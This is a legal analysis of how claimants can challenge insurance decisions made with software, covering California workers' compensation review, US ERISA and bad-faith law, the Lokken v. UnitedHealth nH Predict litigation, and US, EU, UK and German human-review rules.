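Before 2013, a California worker could take a treatment dispute to a workers' compensation judge. Legislators then gave these decisions to doctors, expecting them to be made faster, more cheaply and more scientifically. The California Court of Appeal's *Illinois Midwest Insurance Agency LLC v. Workers' Compensation Appeals Board* (2025) sets out which questions judges can still decide.

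A worker can challenge an independent medical review before the Workers' Compensation Appeals Board on five grounds: the state exceeded its powers, someone obtained the result by fraud, the reviewer had a conflict of interest, the result came from bias such as racial bias, or it rested on a plain factual mistake that anyone could recognise without medical expertise. The statute, as published by FindLaw, requires clear and convincing evidence. A worker who succeeds gets only another medical review, because no judge may overrule the reviewers on medical necessity.

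The board has interpreted the factual-mistake ground narrowly, so it may help less than it appears to when software misreads a file. In LexisNexis' *California WCAB Panel Takes Strict Literal Approach to IMR Appeals*, the lawyer Robert Rassp describes a ruling that the ground did not apply when the insurer had failed to tell the reviewer how the injury happened. In *Stevens v. Workers' Compensation Appeals Board*, the court rejected a constitutional challenge to the scheme, finding that workers had enough opportunity to present evidence. But it gave workers slightly more scope to appeal by allowing the board to check whether a reviewer had refused a kind of care that the guidelines authorise.

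A dispute can bypass the medical reviewers in two recognised situations, when both sides agree to resolve it differently or when the insurer misses the deadline for its own utilization review. The second exception comes from the case of Jose Dubon, whose surgeon requested a spinal operation in 2013. The insurer's reviewing doctor listed one of the surgeon's reports, one MRI scan and 18 unidentified pages, and found no evidence that other treatment had failed. Many reports missing from that list showed that other treatment had failed. A judge called this "a critical error" but concluded that she could not award the surgery.

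The Workers' Compensation Appeals Board first ruled that serious flaws like this allowed a judge to decide. Later in 2014, after its membership changed, the board reversed itself. *Dubon v. World Restoration, Inc* (2014) holds that only lateness allows a judge to decide, and that all other defects go to independent medical review.

This rule favors timely refusals over careful ones. The worker gets a paper review if the doctor signs the refusal on time, even without reading the file, but a judge may decide the dispute if the doctor misses the deadline, even after reading every page. Software that gets refusals out on time therefore makes it less likely that a judge will see them, even if they are poor decisions.

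Nanez reached a judge because the insurer had never sent his doctor's request to utilization review. The judge treated this as missing the deadline and awarded him the care in January 2026. The board upheld the award in April, nearly eight months after the request. He got a much fuller examination than a paper review would have given him, but he waited far longer.

The law is less settled when an insurer stops care it has been approving. Orlando Rodriguez, a mechanic with a severe brain injury, received home care in six-week blocks. The claims administrator, Illinois Midwest, approved at least eight requests before refusing one in September 2019. A judge and the board held that Illinois Midwest could not stop the care without evidence that his condition had changed. In November 2025 the appeals court disagreed and ruled that every disputed request must go through the medical reviewers.

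The California Supreme Court took up the case in January 2026, which removed the ruling's binding force. According to GMSR's *Illinois Midwest Ins. Agency LLC v. Workers' Comp. Appeals Bd*, one question before the court is whether there is an exception for ongoing treatment that the employer has already authorised. *Sandhagen Is Dead Is Dubon II on the Way Out* (2025), by Bradford & Barthel, the law firm that represented Illinois Midwest, suggests that the *Dubon* decisions could also be challenged.

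The appeals court's approach would put someone like Rodriguez at a disadvantage. Each approval lasts six weeks, so an insurer that uses software to look for care to end would get eight or nine chances a year to refuse. One successful refusal could last 12 months.

### Disputes over whether work caused the injury

If the insurer had told the warehouse worker that his disc was worn before the accident, it would be disputing the cause of his condition rather than the need for a scan. That dispute would go to a workers' compensation judge, who can hear the worker and other witnesses, compare medical opinions and decide whether the insurer is liable.

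The insurer's stated reason therefore determines the forum, even when the injury and the unpaid bill are the same. Software that selects a standard reason for the letter may also determine whether the worker ever speaks to the person deciding his case. A person should check that the reason matches the dispute before the letter goes out.

An insurer's delay can also help the worker. California generally presumes that an injury is covered if the insurer does not reject the claim within 90 days of receiving the claim form. An insurer could reasonably use software to avoid missing that deadline, but automatically rejecting a claim on day 89 would defeat the purpose of giving the insurer time to investigate.

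Many of these disputes settle before a judge rules. California requires a settlement conference before trial, and Florida generally requires mediation. A mediator helps both sides negotiate but cannot impose a result, and usually has no reason to find out how the insurer reached its original decision. A worker can therefore settle without learning that software summarised her file badly.

Some settlements also end the right to future treatment. If the courier settled after ten weeks, before anyone found her torn tendon, she might have to pay for the operation herself. In California a judge must approve such a settlement, which gives someone outside the insurer a chance to notice the problem, but only if the papers contain some sign of the tear.

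### Appraisal, arbitration and ombudsmen

Many US property and car policies provide for appraisal when the insurer and policyholder disagree about value. Each chooses an appraiser, and the two appraisers choose an umpire to settle any difference. Appraisal suits disputes over valuation software because the appraisers value the item afresh, without having to explain what the program did wrong. Clippinger gained about $4,000 this way. Appraisers decide the amount of a loss but generally cannot decide whether the policy covers it.

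An arbitrator can decide both questions if the policy allows it. Some US car policies use arbitration for injuries caused by uninsured drivers. Arbitration is usually quicker than a trial, but courts seldom overturn an award just because the arbitrator made a mistake. It is also normally private, so when one claimant discovers a faulty deduction, later claimants may not benefit. Some states restrict arbitration clauses in insurance policies.

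Ombudsmen are cheaper for claimants. In the UK, a customer first complains to the insurer, which normally has eight weeks to respond, and can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. The decision binds the insurer if the customer accepts it; otherwise, the customer can still go to court.

An ombudsman also sees complaints from many customers, so it is better placed than a single arbitrator to notice that a program keeps making the same mistake. But the service mainly protects an insurer's own customers. The courier could use it against her own car insurer but generally not against the other driver's.

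### Internal appeals and deference in US courts

US claimants often have to use the insurer's own appeals before suing over a benefit. Lawyers call this exhausting administrative remedies. It gives the insurer a chance to correct its mistake and produces a record for the court. Courts can excuse claimants from this requirement when an appeal would be futile or the insurer has not followed its own procedures. In *Lokken*, a judge excused the patients suing over nH Predict.

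In employer plans, the internal appeal may matter more than the lawsuit. ERISA applies to most health and disability benefits from private employers, but not to workers' compensation, Medicare or plans that people buy individually. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a judge should decide a claim afresh unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret the terms or decide who qualifies. Employers and insurers responded by adding such clauses to their plans. Where a plan has one, the judge asks only whether the refusal was reasonable.

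Suppose the courier's employer plan refuses to cover shoulder surgery. Her surgeon recommends the operation, but the plan's doctor recommends more physiotherapy. A judge deciding afresh could find the surgeon more convincing and order the plan to pay. Under the deferential standard, the judge could agree with the surgeon and still rule for the plan, because physiotherapy was a reasonable choice.

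The judge will also usually consider only the evidence the plan had when it made its final decision. If the courier leaves a scan out of her internal appeal because she expects to explain everything in court, she may never be able to use it. Few people without a lawyer would guess this from a letter inviting them to appeal.

Deference makes most sense when someone has exercised judgement. If software refused the surgery and a doctor signed without opening the file, the courier could argue that nobody used the discretion the court is deferring to. The Supreme Court gave her some support in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), which held that judges should consider the conflict of interest when the same company decides and pays claims, but give it less weight if the company has taken steps to ensure accuracy. Planted-error tests could show whether those steps worked.

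The plan could still correct a careless first decision on appeal. Federal rules require someone other than the first decision-maker or that person's subordinate to decide the appeal, without deferring to the original refusal. The new decision-maker must consult a suitable health professional if the dispute depends on medical judgement. If the plan follows these rules properly, the court will mostly be judging the appeal decision, and the software's role in the first one may hardly matter. That is fair to the courier, but it does not help members who received the same automated refusal and did not appeal.

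Many states prohibit discretionary clauses in insurance policies. Those laws don't apply to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays claims from its own money and often hires an insurer to process them. According to KFF, private employers' self-funded plans cover most insured people under 65.

### Does the software's figure anchor the settlement?

An adjuster who has seen the program's figure may anchor on it, and critics expect this to affect the settlement. An experiment in Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) makes this plausible. US magistrate judges set damages in an invented injury case, but some first ruled on a groundless motion to dismiss, which argued that the claim was worth less than $75,000. Those judges awarded about 29% less on average than the others. If an irrelevant number can influence judges this much, one that looks relevant could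 easily influence an adjuster or a mediator.

Evidence from real settlements is harder to interpret. Allstate tuned Colossus to its own past settlements, so the program's valuations would tend to match the settlements even if every adjuster ignored the program.

The program's figure could also limit what the adjuster may pay, rather than anchor the adjuster's own estimate. Suppose the courier asks for $8,000 and the adjuster has authority to pay no more than $4,200. A settlement of $4,200 would look like anchoring even if the adjuster privately thought the injury was worth $6,000. Hiding the program's figure until the adjuster has made an estimate would reduce anchoring, but it would not help an adjuster who needs a manager's permission to pay more.

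Claimants often don't see the figure, so it can influence them only through the insurer's offer. An offer from an adjuster who used no software might anchor them just as strongly. Lawyers can counter a low offer with a high demand or with examples of similar cases, which suggests the effect is strongest on people who negotiate alone.

No one appears to have published an experiment that separates these effects in insurance claims. An insurer could run one by hiding the program's figure from adjusters in a randomly chosen half of similar claims, then comparing first offers, final payments and the number of disputes. Anchoring is a good reason for caution, but without such a test no one can reliably estimate how much money claimants lose to it.

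### England's injury portal and proposals for online justice

A public scale of payments gives claimants a figure to compare with an offer. England and Wales have used one for whiplash injuries from road accidents since May 2021, when the Official Injury Claim portal opened. The portal handles claims in which the injury itself is worth up to £5,000 and the whole claim is worth no more than £10,000. The courier's shoulder sprain would probably qualify.

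She describes the accident online, and the other driver's insurer normally has 30 working days to accept fault, accept part of it or deny it. The insurer decides this before she gets the medical report on which it will base an offer. If it denies fault completely, she can ask a court to decide fault first. Otherwise the two sides negotiate through the portal, and she can go to court if they can't agree.

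This order is useful because she learns early whether fault is in dispute, but it also means she starts from the insurer's version of the accident. If software has put her share of the blame at 25%, the portal doesn't require the insurer to show her how the software reached that number. The whiplash scale fixes much of the value of her injury, so she may have the most to lose on fault. Most claimants still use a lawyer or another representative, although the government designed the portal for people to use without one.

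In 2015 a Civil Justice Council advisory group chaired by Richard Susskind recommended an online court with three tiers for England and Wales. Software would first help people understand their problem and options, human facilitators would then help them reach agreement, and judges would decide the remaining cases, mostly from written submissions. In 2016 Lord Justice Briggs proposed a similar sequence in which court officers would do much of the routine work and people would be able to ask a judge to reconsider an officer's decision.

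Sir Geoffrey Vos, as Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, later argued for linking the courts to online services that resolve disputes before they reach court. A claimant's information would move with her case, so she would not have to start again. Parliament created an Online Procedure Rule Committee in 2022 to write rules for online proceedings, which has also consulted on standards for services that people use before going to court.

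In a 2022 lecture, Vos said he expected machines to make some decisions eventually, starting with very minor ones. He said the parties must know which decisions a machine has made and must always be able to appeal to a human judge. The first condition goes further than the US notice rules, which let an insurer refuse treatment without mentioning software.

The second condition protects people only if they use it. Patients appeal about one in nine Medicare Advantage refusals, and a far smaller share of marketplace refusals, even though the first appeal doesn't involve a court. People might also fail to use a right to a judge at the end of an online process, especially in disputes over a few hundred pounds. Medicare Advantage partly addresses this problem by automatically sending refusals upheld on appeal to an independent reviewer. An online service could likewise send a dispute to a judge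 when negotiation fails, unless the claimant chooses to stop. This wouldn't help claimants who accept the first offer because they don't know it is too low.

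## Proving in court how the decision was made

A claimant in court often doesn't have to prove anything about software. If the courier sues for a benefit under her own car policy, she has to show that the policy covers her loss and how large the loss is. The judge can order payment without finding out whether a person or a program refused the claim.

How the insurer decided matters if it promised that a doctor would decide, if the claimant alleges discrimination or bad faith, or if she wants to sue on behalf of everyone whose claim the insurer refused using the same program. She then has to prove what happened inside the company, though she may have only a letter. The insurer holds nearly all the evidence, including the model and its settings, the logs of who opened which file and for how long, and the targets it set for staff.

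### Needing evidence to get evidence

In a US federal lawsuit, the plaintiff's complaint must first contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. If it does, each side can demand documents and answers from the other, a process called discovery. Each request must be relevant, and the cost of answering it must be proportionate to the needs of the case. At trial, the plaintiff must show that their account is more likely true than not.

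Cen and colleagues found that disputes over automated systems often stall at discovery. The company controls the evidence and can demand that a claimant justify a request for records, even when only those records contain the information needed to justify it. The researchers call this the "privatization of proof." In *Huskey*, for example, the homeowners had to argue for access to State Farm's screening tools before they knew which tools it used.

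The company holds the model, the data, the design documents and the logs, and it also has the experts, computing power and testing equipment needed to make sense of them. A claimant who wins access to a model may be unable to pay anyone to test it. But Cen and colleagues point out that one kind of access can often replace another. She may learn as much from detailed logs and a chance to run test cases as from the source code, with less risk to the company's secrets.

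Their examples come mostly from criminal, immigration and copyright cases, so they don't show how often insurers succeed in withholding evidence. The most detailed insurance example is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*.

### Seven claims against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and another family sued in November 2023, and more patients joined later. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth replaced doctors' decisions with nH Predict, which estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital.

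The plaintiffs brought seven claims under state law. One alleged that UnitedHealth had broken the terms of its contract, and another that it had breached the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to undermine what the contract promises. The other five were unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, and three claims based on Oregon, Minnesota and California laws about unfair business practices or claims handling. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss all seven in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

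UnitedHealth argued that the patients had sued too early, because none of them had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal. Tunheim agreed that the requirement applied but excused the patients from it. Patients who lose coverage during a nursing home stay have to pay or leave, and a later payment can't undo an injury or death that follows. The patients also alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever someone won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final level. If so, almost nobody could finish the process. Tunheim had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth did either.

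The patients then lost five claims because federal Medicare law displaces state law on the same subject. The bad-faith claim, for example, would have required the court to judge whether the refusals and the use of nH Predict were reasonable, but Medicare's rules already govern how insurers make coverage decisions.

The two contract claims survived because they depend on UnitedHealth's documents, which told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. The court can compare that statement with what happened. Judge Tunheim dismissed the separate bad-faith claim, although Cen and colleagues describe the case as continuing partly on bad faith. The surviving good-faith claim is part of contract law, and he later confirmed that the patients could rely only on breaches of the coverage documents.

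### What the 90% figure measures

The patients' original *Class Action Complaint* alleged that UnitedHealth knew its model had a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Their amended complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, instead alleges that over 90% of claim denials and over 80% of prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal.

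The 90% is therefore the overturn rate for contested refusals, not the error rate for all refusals. If patients contest only 0.2% of refusals, it is almost no evidence about the other 99.8%. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the allegation and adds that part of it appears to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market.

A very high reversal rate is believable, since the health department's inspector general found that when patients contested a naviHealth refusal of nursing facility admission, insurers reversed it 97% of the time. But that figure doesn't measure the program's accuracy either. A proper test would compare its predicted lengths of stay with how long patients actually needed care.

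### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery into two stages. The first would have covered only whether nH Predict replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, after which the company planned to ask for judgment. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025 because the individual and class questions overlapped too much. Under UnitedHealth's plan, the case might have ended on the basis of a few carefully reviewed files, before the patients saw how the company handled other people's claims.

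The two sides then argued over seven groups of records. The table summarises the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), which Elkins issued in March for the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | Elkins refused or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Claims procedures and training | Records on skilled nursing since 2017, and analyses of nH Predict | Records on inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
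| Design of nH Predict | Its goals, expected benefits, how it works and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Records on post-acute claims and projected savings | Company-wide value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI in post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into other AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of post-acute coordinators and medical directors | The same records for all other naviHealth staff |
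| Internal AI Review Board | Its reviews of nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing |
| Notices ending coverage | Names and contact details of staff, beyond those in the named patients' cases | Full details of the thousands of employees involved |

The staff records may be more useful than the source code, because the contract claim depends on who made the decisions. Evaluations and disciplinary records could show whether a doctor felt free to disagree with the program, which the code can't. They could also show whether the reported goal of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction applied to individual patients or to an average.

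The refusal to open the records on rehabilitation and long-term hospitals is harder on the patients. UnitedHealth submitted a declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those facilities, and the patients had no evidence to contradict it. But Senate investigators found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for those facilities also rose steeply between 2019 and 2022. If the declaration is right, something other than nH Predict must have caused that increase. Comparing facilities with and without the tool could have helped either side.

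UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, because it had to collect records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to seek permission to sue as a class, and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Both dates could still change, since on 1 September Elkins gave the patients another month for their expert evidence and told the two sides to propose other changes, according to the same court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). By then, nearly three years after the first complaint, no court had decided whether nH Predict made any of the refusals.

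National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) argues that the principles of the March order apply to all kinds of insurance. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, tie the order more closely to UnitedHealth's promise that clinicians would decide. Their reading fits the order better, because Elkins tested each request against the contract claims. Patients whose insurer made no such promise would need another reason to see the same kinds of records.

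### When the insurer answers that a person decided

UnitedHealth's main defence is that a doctor makes every decision to refuse care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who review each patient's clinical information individually. If this account is accurate, UnitedHealth kept its promise.

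An insurer can also defeat a class action by arguing that thousands of employees made thousands of separate decisions. To sue together, people need a shared question that one trial can answer for all of them. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court stopped about 1.5 million women from suing together over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had made those decisions at their own discretion. If the insurer's argument succeeds, each claimant has to sue alone, often over too little money to pay for a lawyer and an expert.

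State Farm makes this argument in *Huskey*. In September 2023 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed two of the homeowners' claims under the Fair Housing Act but let them pursue one over discriminatory terms and services. They have to prove that one of State Farm's policies had an unequal effect without justification, but not that the company intended to discriminate. According to Cen and colleagues, the homeowners may have to sue individually if the court accepts that employees handled each insurance claim at their own discretion.

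Claimants can respond that superficial review is itself a shared practice. If an insurer tells all its doctors to sign refusals in batches, one set of logs could prove it for every patient. The patients suing Cigna over PxDx can make this argument strongly, because they allege that its doctors refused about one claim a second. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of that case proceed. The patients' plans called for a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary, and the judge was not persuaded that signing the software's refusals met that requirement. Potter reports that Cigna was still contesting the case in September 2026 and that Humana faced a class action much like *Lokken*.

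Proving that software made the decision may not be enough for a class action. No one disputed that State Farm applied the same haggling deduction to Clippinger and about 90,000 other car owners, but the Sixth Circuit held that each owner's loss was a separate question. The *Lokken* patients face a similar problem because their proposed class consists of people who lost benefits "due to" nH Predict, and a claims database may not record why a doctor refused coverage. In March 2026, another judge in the same district rejected a class action against UMR, a UnitedHealth company, over coverage of HIV prevention. The patients' expert had used claims data to infer why doctors ordered certain tests, and the judge found this method too unreliable for identifying class members, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026).

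In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the *Lokken* patients argue that members overpaid for insurance that promised decisions by clinicians. This theory could avoid the need to examine every refusal. Suppose a plan costs $30 a month but would be worth only $25 without that promise. Each member would lose $60 a year, even if every refusal was medically correct. But $60 is tiny compared with the cost of a nursing home, and many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium of their own. Alternatively, the patients seek compensation for the breach itself.

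UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The patients objected that the company had raised this defence more than a year late. They also cited a Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had not told its regulator about the disputed practice. Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defence in September 2026, but the court still has to decide whether it applies.

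### Trade secrets and the records a judge needs

Companies often object that their software is a trade secret, but US courts can still order them to disclose it, usually under a protective order that limits who can see the material and how they can use it. For example, a judge might let only the claimant's lawyers and an independent expert inspect the code, on a computer without internet access. In the March order, Elkins refused access to nH Predict's source code because it was irrelevant to the contract claims, not because it was secret.

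Courts have often accepted a general description of a program in place of its code. Cen and colleagues found 24 US proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. But a description can omit the decisive detail. When another court ordered the release of code for a different DNA program, an audit found that the program ignored some weak evidence, which could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty. The program's documentation had not revealed this.

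A general description of an insurance system could also leave out a flaw in its formula. In general terms, Michigan's fraud software compared claimants' benefits with their wages, which sounds reasonable. Only the rule itself would show that it spread a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. Someone challenging a calculation therefore needs the formula or the chance to test it, while someone asking whether a doctor read her file mostly needs logs.

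If the warehouse worker in the earlier example wanted to show how his insurer decided to refuse the back scan, these records would let a judge reconstruct most of the decision without any source code.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings on that day | Whether any warning sign could override the 42-day wait |
| Documents received and data entered, with times | Whether the letter about his foot had arrived, and whether anyone recorded the symptom |
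| The screen the reviewing doctor saw | Whether it included the letter or only "day 14, no warning signs" |
| Files opened and time before signing | Whether the doctor could have read the letter |
| Staff targets and evaluations | Whether the doctor had a reason to agree with the software |

Insurers may not keep all of this. A company generally has to preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it may have replaced the model or deleted the logs by then. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant challenged immigration software called Chinook, whose spreadsheets the authorities deleted daily. The court found that the officer had made the decision freely, although the applicant couldn't examine everything the officer had seen. An insurer that saves each refusal's inputs, output and review history would make such disputes cheaper to resolve and could use those records to defend a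 careful decision.

The insurers' objections to broad disclosure have some merit, because logs contain other patients' medical details and searching nine years of email is expensive. A court can reduce both problems by ordering a random sample of files with the names removed. If the median review time in a sample of 400 refusals were two seconds, the patients would have little need for the other files to prove that careful review was not the normal practice.

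### Bad faith and the correct refusal that nobody checked

Outside Medicare Advantage, a policyholder may be able to sue for bad faith. Under ordinary contract law, an insurer that wrongly denies a $10,000 claim usually risks paying little more than the $10,000 it already owed, and it keeps the money if the policyholder gives up. US courts developed bad-faith claims to correct that incentive by allowing damages beyond the benefit.

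The usual tests focus on the outcome. According to Schwarcz, one common test is whether the insurer refused a claim it clearly owed rather than one that was "fairly debatable". Many states also require evidence that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing, or recklessly ignored that possibility. A log showing that nobody read the file could help prove recklessness. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* reports that lawyers at Cohen Ziffer, a firm that represents policyholders, also recommend asking for training data, which might show that an insurer designed its software to reduce payouts.

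Courts increasingly consider the process as well, such as whether the insurer investigated promptly and adequately. But in almost every state, a policyholder can't recover for a bad process without at least showing that the insurer reached the wrong result. The reasoning is that bad-faith law exists to make insurers pay what they owe, so someone who was owed nothing has not suffered the harm the law was meant to prevent.

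Washington is one of the few exceptions. In *Coventry Associates v. American States Insurance Co.* (1998), its Supreme Court held that a policyholder can sue over a bad-faith investigation even if the insurer was right to refuse coverage. She must prove that the investigation harmed her, and even if she wins, she doesn't receive the benefit itself.

Suppose the courier buys her own disability policy, and the insurer refuses her claim because software found an old shoulder injury. An employee signs the refusal without opening the file. She spends $1,200 on a specialist's report proving the old injury was to her other shoulder. The insurer then discovers that her policy had lapsed before the accident, so it owed her nothing. In most states she would have no bad-faith claim. In Washington she could try to recover the $1,200, because a proper investigation would have found the lapse before she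 paid for the report.

The majority rule spares courts from holding trials about claims that the insurer was right to refuse, but it also gives insurers little reason to examine refusals that software is likely to get right. If a program's refusals are correct 95% of the time, the people it wrongly refuses still need someone to find the mistake, and nobody can tell which refusals are wrong without examining them.

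Many patients can't bring bad-faith claims. *Lokken* shows the obstacle in Medicare Advantage, and ERISA generally blocks state bad-faith claims over private employers' health plans. The courier normally couldn't sue the other driver's insurer for bad faith either, because most states let only an insurer's own policyholders do so.

### What injured workers can use

Workers' compensation claimants have even fewer of these options. Many states extend the employer's protection from lawsuits to the insurer's handling of the claim. In *King v. CompPartners* (2018), the California Supreme Court applied that protection to utilization review. A reviewer had refused further medication for Kirk King, a worker with a back injury. King stopped taking it suddenly, had seizures, and sued because nobody had warned him of the risk. The court held that he could seek a remedy only within the workers' compensation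 system.

That system may penalise an insurer, but often by much less than a bad-faith verdict would. California can add up to 25%, capped at $10,000, to a payment that an insurer unreasonably delays or refuses. If an insurer withheld four weekly payments of $600, the penalty could be at most $600. A few states, including Iowa and Colorado, let workers sue compensation insurers for bad faith. A worker may also have a claim against a different insurer. In *Silberg v. California Life Insurance Co.* (1974), the California Supreme Court found that a health insurer had acted in bad faith by paying nothing while a compensation dispute was pending, even though it could have recovered the money later.

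Workers can ask for records in a compensation case too, but the judge will usually consider only what that worker is owed. A *Lokken*-style request for years of staff evaluations would probably fail, and compensation tribunals generally don't hear class actions. In California, a judge can decide a treatment dispute if the insurer missed the deadline for utilization review, so the most useful record may be a timestamp showing that the review was late. A log showing that the doctor signed on time after only two seconds would not allow the judge to decide the dispute.

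## What the law requires a person to decide

Laws on human review are meant to ensure that a person reviews the software's decision on a claim, usually before a refusal goes out. They differ mainly in the review trigger, which is the event or score that sends a claim to a person. The table gives an example of each type of trigger, with the key words from the law.

| What brings in a person | Example | Key wording | Status |
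|---|---|---|---|
| Software would be the only basis for a refusal or reduction | Florida HB 527 | "may not be made solely on the basis of an artificial intelligence system" | Failed in March 2026 |
| The insurer wants to refuse care as medically unnecessary | California SB 1120 | "only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" | In force since January 2025 |
| Software does not approve the request | Washington SB 5395 | "may not be used without human review to deny care" | In force since June 2026 |
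| The claimant asks | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" | In force since May 2018 |
| The claimant asks | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | Replaces Article 22 in the UK |

### Refusals that software cannot make alone

A ban on using software as the sole basis for a decision is the easiest of these rules to satisfy. Nebraska's 2025 law bars reviewers from basing decisions "solely" on an AI-based algorithm, according to Young (2026) in *AI and Insurance Claims*. If a doctor signs 50 recommended refusals in ten seconds, the insurer can argue that the doctor's approval was a second basis. Under Georgia's stricter law, a qualified person must conduct a review in which a clinical peer takes part, and software may not override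 that peer's judgment.

According to DLA Piper (2024), California's SB 1120 allows only a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary and bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. The law also requires the decision to draw on the patient's own records and not "solely on a group dataset", so a length of stay predicted from similar patients would not be enough to end someone's care. Some summaries describe SB 1120 as a ban on using software as the sole basis for a decision, but the law is stricter than that.

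Before SB 1120, California law already gave these decisions to licensed clinicians who were competent in the medical issues, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill (*SB 1120*). SB 1120 added limits on the software and a list of what the clinician must consider.

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which passed both chambers with no votes against, expressly allows algorithms to process and approve prior authorization requests. Only a licensed clinician may refuse one as medically unnecessary, after considering the doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. For the warehouse worker with the dragging foot, a rule like this would require a clinician to consider the doctor's letter before refusing the request, though it wouldn't guarantee that the clinician noticed the symptom.

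The Washington law also gives an insurer three days, excluding holidays, to decide a standard electronic request and one day to decide an urgent one. These periods begin only when the request contains the necessary information, so an insurer can delay a decision by asking for more. The refusal notice must give the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw the decision, so a patient can see whether that specialty is relevant to the treatment.

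But the Washington rule covers only prior authorization, so it would not apply to Cigna's PxDx, which compares codes after treatment. SB 1120 applies before, during and after treatment, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

### Review at the claimant's request

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits software from making a decision alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the claimant explain her side, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

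The article doesn't define how much human involvement takes a decision outside its scope. In their guidance, European data protection regulators say that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance does not have the force of a statute.

The UK's 2025 act largely lifts the general prohibition found in European law. It allows organisations to let software make significant decisions if they inform people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. The prohibition remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. A British insurer could therefore value the courier's written-off car automatically and offer a review afterwards, but it would usually need her explicit consent or a specific legal basis to decide her injury claim automatically.

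California has a partial equivalent in privacy rules that took effect in January 2026. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and can require notice and either an opt-out or an appeal. Gross (2026), in *Calif. Automation Rules Highlight Insurance AI Challenges*, reports that lawyers expect disputes over how far the rules apply to insurers, because the rules exclude personal information that the state's insurance code already covers. The rules do not appear to let individuals sue.

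A right to request review costs insurers much less than reviewing every refusal because few people use such rights, but that low use is also its main weakness. If claimants requested review as rarely as US marketplace patients appeal refused bills, a person would review three in every thousand refusals.

### Germany's exception for insurance

Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act gives insurers two further exceptions to Article 22. Software may decide a request under an insurance contract if it grants what the person asked for. It may also apply binding fee rules for medical treatment, even if the customer gets less than the full amount. In that case the insurer must offer human intervention, let the customer respond and contest the decision, and explain these rights no later than when it notifies the customer of the decision. Both exceptions allow the use of health data. DSGVO-Portal's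 *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* has the text in English.

Suppose a privately insured patient submits a doctor's bill for €100 and the binding fee schedule allows €80. The software may pay €80 and tell her she can ask for a person to review the other €20. The software cannot decide on its own that the treatment was unnecessary, because that is a medical judgment, not a fee rule.

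German insurers want a much wider exception. Their association, GDV, makes its case in two submissions on a proposed reform, published together as *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes*. In its example, a customer with accident insurance claims a daily hospital allowance for 11 days, but the hospital certificate shows only 10. Software could read the certificate and pay for 10 days immediately, and the customer could contact the insurer about the eleventh. Section 37 does not allow this, because the customer gets less than they claimed and no medical fee schedule is involved.

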